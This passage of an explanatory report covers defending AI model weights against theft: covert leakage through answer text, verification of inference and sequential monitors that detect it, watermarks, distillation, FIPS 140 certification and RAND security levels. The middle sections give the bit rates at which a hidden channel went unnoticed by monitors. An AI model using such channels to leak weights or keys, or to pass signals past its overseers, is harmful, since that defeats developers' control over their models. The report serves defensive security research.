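They also estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4 by hiding its weights in answers sent to 200,000 fake accounts. In their text-only scenario, the thief can use a tenth of each answer, or 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed 32-fold would take 188 days. If each account also received one image a day, those times would fall to 118 days and under 4 days.

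The estimate turns these times into a chance of success by assuming that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. A thief who needs 188 days would then succeed 83 percent of the time. If the daily chance were 1 percent, the thief would succeed about 15 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the real daily chance, so the times are more informative than the probabilities. The estimate also ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which might give the thief away.

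### Three changes to the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add about a day to a two-week theft.

Brown and colleagues also examined a proposal to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose one step multiplies by 3 and the next by 2, for a total of 6. On Tuesday the defender changes them to 6 and 1. A thief who took the first number on Monday and the second on Tuesday would have 3 and 1, which multiply to 3 instead of 6. But an intruder on the server can see both numbers at once and convert them to a standard form before sending anything out. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief could make a single layer usable again this way with little computation. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but the defence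 does not work by itself.

They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that records which server a copy came from and when. Suppose the owner secretly picks 1,000 weights, adds a tiny amount to half of them and subtracts it from the other half. Nobody could see the change in any one weight, but the owner can detect it by comparing the totals of the two halves. The real mark stores 128 bits, takes a tenth of a second to compute, and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without an error.

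That is a mild test, since the thief in the compression experiments trained on up to a billion tokens. Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The owner needs the stolen weights to read the mark. If Meta had marked each approved researcher's copy of LLaMA differently, a watermark could have shown whose copy ended up on 4chan.

### Checking answers for hidden data

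The fake accounts in that estimate receive ordinary-looking text. A compromised server might write "blue" to send a 0 and "clear" to send a 1 where either word would fit, so a filter for strange messages would not flag the text.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of requests on an isolated server and comparing the answers. A model normally picks its words partly at random, but the second server can reuse the seed that generated the random numbers. Suppose "blue" has a score of 5.0 and "clear" has 4.5. If the random numbers from the seed add 0.3 to "blue" and 1.2 to "clear", then "clear" wins by 5.7 to 5.3, and something is wrong if the first server wrote "blue".

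Honest servers sometimes disagree too, because computers round off numbers and may add them in a different order. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of tokens could change this way. In a 500-token answer, an intruder could choose between two tokens in about ten places, enough to hide roughly 10 bits.

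In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an intruder could send out through the answers to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. For a 1-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they calculate that a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the weights take up one byte per parameter, compressing them to 1.15 bits per parameter would cut the 200 days to about 29. Their paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another.

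The check takes less compute than producing the answers, because the second server can process a finished answer in a single pass and has to check only a sample. But the second server needs its own copy of the weights, and the developer has to keep intruders out of it. The check also works only if the intruder has no other way to send a signal, such as varying the delay between answers.

Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how much suspicious text should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule that raises the alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. The rule never caught the attack when the intruder did not know the seed, but it raised an alarm in every run of honest traffic.

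Their replacement adds up evidence over many answers. Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch and halves it after each answer without one. In honest traffic these changes balance out on average, and the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Four mismatches in a row would take it past 900. (The real monitor adjusts the multipliers as it goes and combines several scores.)

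The new monitor caught the intruder who lacked the seed in every run, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed could hide data only where two words were almost tied, and sometimes escaped detection. On one model, the monitor caught this intruder every time at 0.026 bits per token. On another, it had raised no alarm after 250 answers at 0.030 bits per token, although it might have in a longer test.

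At 0.030 bits per token, an intruder would need about 40 trillion tokens to send Large 4 compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, sending the model would take around ten months, even if the intruder controlled every server. But a 256-bit key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

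That matters for models on customers' premises, where the host already has the encrypted weights. A dishonest host who found a bug in the inference software could hide the 32-byte decryption key in a few answers and then decrypt the file, without having to extract a terabyte of weights. The developer could not check the answers for hidden data, because NVIDIA's design keeps customers' prompts and answers secret from the developer.

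### Answers that train an imitation

Suppose all these protections worked perfectly. The answers would still leave the building, and a rival can learn from them.

In model extraction, an attacker tries to calculate the weights themselves. A model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a score for every possible token. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and returns the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4) for three prompts. An observer can see that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and so learns something about the last layer without access to the weights. In a 2024 paper cited by Brown and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered a model's exact last layer from queries alone. That is one layer of many, and a service that returns only text gives an observer much less information.

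Distillation is the greater commercial threat because it doesn't require recovering any weights. If the answers in the 16 million exchanges Anthropic complained about averaged 500 tokens, they came to 8 billion tokens, or about 36 gigabytes of text. Even a 1 Mbit/s limit would let that through in just over three days. Checking the answers for hidden data would find nothing, because each was what the model should have written.

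Brown and colleagues note that models trained by distillation typically perform significantly worse than the original. A thief with the weights gets all of the model's abilities, but distillation mainly captures those the rival thought to ask about. Developers can limit distillation by checking who their customers are and watching for unusual patterns of questions, as they would for any other misuse of the service.

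### Whether developers could build such a cluster soon

The case for optimism is that most of the parts already exist. Apple and Google have combined hardware from three companies into a service for the public, NVIDIA reports little loss of speed, and limiting outgoing data needs no new science. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, estimate that their checks could give defenders months or years instead of days to respond to a theft. On this view, a well-funded developer could put the parts together within a few years.

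Some of the doubts concern the hardware. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that users of these systems still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, among others. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix would require new processors, so developers would have to replace their existing machines.

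Research is a bigger obstacle, because a cluster that returns only answers would suit a public chatbot but would be useless to someone studying the weights or training the next model. Thiergart and some of RAND's experts had similar objections to drastic limits on access.

A developer could plausibly build this kind of cluster in its own guarded data centres to run a text-only public service, and leave researchers on more open machines. But the research machines hold the same model before its release. A thief who expected the public service to be too well protected could try to steal the weights from the research machines months earlier.

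## FIPS 140 levels and the grading of weight security

A developer that builds a protected cluster still has to convince customers and governments that it works. HSM makers have the same problem, because a buyer can't tell a sound module from a weak one by looking at it. Since the 1990s, makers have had laboratories test their modules against FIPS 140 and have advertised the level each one reaches. In 2024 RAND proposed five levels of weight security for AI developers.

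### The four levels of FIPS 140

FIPS 140 applies to cryptographic modules, which can be hardware or software. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below it and adds more:

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms that pass a laboratory's tests. A program on an ordinary laptop can qualify.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals that show damage if somebody opens the case. According to WinMagic (2026), which sells disk encryption, it also requires role-based authentication, so the module checks whether a user may act as an operator or an administrator.
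- Level 3 adds tamper response, which means that the module erases its readable keys when somebody opens it. It also requires each user to log in as an individual.
- Level 4 adds tamper detection around the whole module and protection against environmental attack, such as extreme cold or an abnormal voltage.

Suppose a thief spends a night alone with a module. At Level 2, the owner finds a broken seal in the morning, but the thief may already have the keys. At Level 3, opening the cover erases the keys, so the thief might drill through the side or chill the module first. A Level 4 module should detect both. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) notes that Level 4 is useful in places without physical protection.

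### From the laboratory to a public certificate

Validation has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer hires an accredited independent laboratory, which tests the module against the standard.
2. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US standards institute NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
3. After the laboratory pays a fee, government reviewers check the report and send back questions. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows whether the next move belongs to the reviewers or to the laboratory.
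4. NIST publishes a certificate that anyone can look up.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, updated 2026) counts more than 5,000 validated modules since the programme began, over 1,000 of them active. One of its newest certificates, number 5581, covers a software library for programs in the Go programming language. The certificate is for overall level 1 and expires in November 2031. It applies only when the library operates "in approved mode" and gives no assurance about the strength of keys that users load from elsewhere.

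### The change to FIPS 140-3

The US government approved the current version, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and its requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes, but Encryption Consulting reports that higher-level modules can now be tested against side-channel attacks, which measure a device without opening it.

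NIST stopped accepting new modules under the old version, FIPS 140-2, by April 2022. The remaining 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), though NIST's own page gives both the 21st and the 22nd. US agencies may still use these modules, and buy more, for existing systems. An agency could therefore replace a broken HSM with another of the same model, but would need a module with a 140-3 certificate for a new system.

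### How long makers wait

The government's review has been slow. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reports that the wait under FIPS 140-3 rose from 647 days in October, apparently of 2023, to 728 the following May. Corsec is a consultancy that helps companies through validation, but it took the figures from a monitoring project based on Amazon's cloud.

In 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec acknowledged in its *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these offered less assurance, because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously, but said the queue had much improved. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation from the rival laboratory Lightship Security, said the measure had not shortened waits significantly. He counted 236 modules in the government's process that September and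 estimated that about 15 people were available to deal with them.

The programme hoped to clear its queue by mid-2026, but sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which saves NIST's list every day, still showed 196 modules on 22 August. That count includes modules under active review, which would be listed even if there were no queue.

Individual cases suggest that waits have fallen from their peak. An earlier version of the Go library was already in the process on 20 May 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, and NIST validated it on 27 April 2026, so it waited at least 342 days. Sec-certs' records also show that an Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the list, an Intel module at least 341, and a Google module at least 192. Four modules are too few to estimate an average wait, and none of these figures includes time in the laboratory.

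New algorithms take longer to reach buyers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the encryption library OpenSSL added two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, but its validated version did not have them until November 2026, about 19 months later. In December, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 module records covered either algorithm, and only six of those were for HSMs. An organisation that must use validated products may therefore have to keep using older cryptography after others have switched to the new algorithms.

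### Flaws that passed the tests

A FIPS certificate is good evidence that a module used approved algorithms correctly in the tests, but weaker evidence that nobody can break the module. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes a certified YubiKey with a security flaw that the ordinary model did not have. FIPS requires a module to test itself at startup, and data left over from this YubiKey's tests got into the first random numbers it produced afterwards. An attacker who collected several of its ECDSA signatures might therefore have been able to calculate the private key.

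Sometimes the approved algorithm is itself insecure. NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, then withdrew it in 2014 because whoever chose its constants might have been able to predict its output. A module could pass a laboratory's check that it followed the specification and still generate predictable keys.

Highly rated products have also had serious security failures. The IBM 4758 was certified at the highest FIPS 140 level when Clayton and Bond extracted its keys using permitted commands. *SoK* (2026), a study of the separate Common Criteria scheme, notes that the ROCA vulnerability affected chips whose evaluators had claimed they could resist highly capable attackers. *sec-certs* (2023) argues that critical flaws in highly rated products call the purpose of certification into question.

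These cases don't show that certified products are worse than uncertified ones. According to *SoK*, an evaluation reliably finds known flaws and simple mistakes if the maker gives the evaluators an honest list of components. It cannot rule out new kinds of attack.

### Patches, startup code and switched-off protections

A certificate applies only to an exact version of the module. If the maker fixes a bug, the new version may need further review before customers can call it validated, so a customer may have to choose between the certificate and the fix.

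Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* looked at 415 validated modules and found that 324 of them, or 78 percent, had no public update after their first validation. A reader, Peter Hesse, commented that the cost and delay of validation encourage makers to leave bugs alone. The figure doesn't prove that makers did so. Only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 by early 2024, according to Corsec, so most of the certificates were fairly new. Makers may also have sent customers fixes that never appeared in the public record. The programme has a separate procedure for known vulnerabilities, and NIST recorded an update to the first Go library about ten weeks after validating it.

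The certificate also covers only what is inside a defined boundary, and many modules rely on startup code outside it. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, a program that checks and loads a device's firmware. Binarly found flaws in the way U-Boot handled files around the signature check. The signature mathematics was sound, so testing the algorithm would not have revealed the flaws. (The post discloses that its author advises Binarly.) Software modules have a similar limit, because the laboratory tests them on particular operating systems and a customer may run them on another.

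Owners can also operate a certified module badly. The 808bits article quotes a sales engineer at an HSM maker as saying that more than 90 percent of customers who bought FIPS-enabled modules ran them with FIPS mode off. This is one unnamed person's estimate, and the article argues that turning the mode off is often sensible, but those customers are not using the configuration that the laboratory tested. DigiNotar's staff left their smartcards in the HSM, which no FIPS level would have prevented.

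### What FIPS 140 has achieved

FIPS 140 gave people who write security rules a short way to describe hardware. The CA/Browser Forum can require Level 3 for certificate authorities' keys and Level 2 for code-signing keys without designing its own tests. A manufacturer can then build one product for many customers, and an auditor can check the product's certificate number.

The scheme also gave US agencies a firm purchasing rule. An archived copy of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says that NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted. The 808bits article criticises the programme but credits it with driving many worthless encryption products off the market, and calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum. Nobody appears to have measured how many thefts this prevented, but it still benefits buyers who could not have tested the products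 themselves.

### RAND's five attackers

RAND defined its levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. The table lists the resources of roughly the strongest operation at each level.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
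| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency's standard operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

The steps between levels are uneven. From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's team grows tenfold and its budget a hundredfold. The SL5 attacker also has methods years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND recommends protections for each level, including the limits on copying and staff access described earlier, but it defines each level by the attacker that the level must withstand. A company that adopted every recommendation and still lost its weights to a small criminal group would not have reached SL3.

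### The first draft of an SL5 standard

In March 2026 an industry task force published a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many companies already use. The catalogue's control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets each organisation choose which ones. The overlay directs AI developers to focus on actions involving the weights or the keys that protect them, and requires one of the two people to have the highest internal clearance.

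Version 0.1 contains 43 such entries, counting each control and enhancement separately. It leaves out most of the ordinary controls a developer would also need and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. A developer can change a password policy in a week, but cannot add a security feature to a chip once the manufacturer has finished designing it. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

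The draft places weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and only tested and signed code can run inside. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

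Other requirements go well beyond normal commercial practice. Two authorised people must always be present in the most secure areas, and metal shielding must block radio signals from the machines. If a developer links its sites, the traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. An undiscovered flaw in one device alone would not expose the traffic.

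Thiergart and colleagues also recognise that an attacker may combine operations that are each harmless alone, as happened with early HSMs. They suggest chips that enforce an approved sequence of operations, or larger blocks of code checked as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either would work for training and interpretability research.

The draft assumes that the most valuable use of such models will be automated AI research inside the company. The network it describes allows no external connections and contains no publicly accessible systems, so a developer could not run a public chatbot on it. The developer decides which models need this protection and sets its own limits on outgoing data, because the draft gives no figures for them.

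### A tested product and a defended organisation

A FIPS level describes one module, while a RAND level describes everything that could let an attacker reach the weights, including staff, buildings and suppliers. A developer could keep its encryption keys in Level 4 HSMs and still leave readable weights on researchers' laptops, which an SL2 attacker might steal.

Two laboratories can follow the same test list and compare results, but the list changes slowly, and an attacker can use methods that aren't on it. RAND's definition adjusts as attacks get cheaper. The TEE.fail team, for example, brought the cost of its equipment within the SL1 budget, although most amateurs would lack the skill and the physical access. After such a discovery, a company's RAND level could fall even if nothing inside the company had changed, while a FIPS certificate can stay active until it expires or NIST acts.

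It is hard to prove that a company meets a RAND level. A company could reasonably test SL3 by hiring ten experts to attack it for several months, but it can't test SL5 by hiring a state agency with a billion dollars and secret methods. A failed test attack would also show only that those attackers had failed. An assessor therefore has to rely partly on a list of protections, and the SL5 draft contains the start of one.

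The two schemes also differ in who judges compliance. Under FIPS 140, a manufacturer pays the laboratory that tests its product, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient, but government reviewers check the report. The SL5 draft lets the developer's chief security officer or a site manager approve its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. They also doubt that private background checks are enough against a state, and suggest developers may need the government's help.

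### The levels developers claim

The 2026 draft gives good reason to doubt that any developer had reached SL5 by then, though it does not update Thiergart's informal estimate that most leading developers were at about SL2. Commercial AI chips did not meet all of the draft's hardware requirements, and the task force was unsure whether suitable chips would be available in time. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which notes that they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

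Developers' policies mostly describe the protection they aim for. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended specific RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but this did not show that the company met those levels. Anthropic used its own scale that year. The stricter of the two standards it then had in force excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so Anthropic did not claim to stop the attackers in RAND's top two levels.

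Neither policy included an outside assessor's finding that the company had reached a RAND level. RAND does not accredit laboratories or issue certificates, so customers have no register of the levels reached by companies that hold the weights, as they do on NIST's website for the Go library's level.
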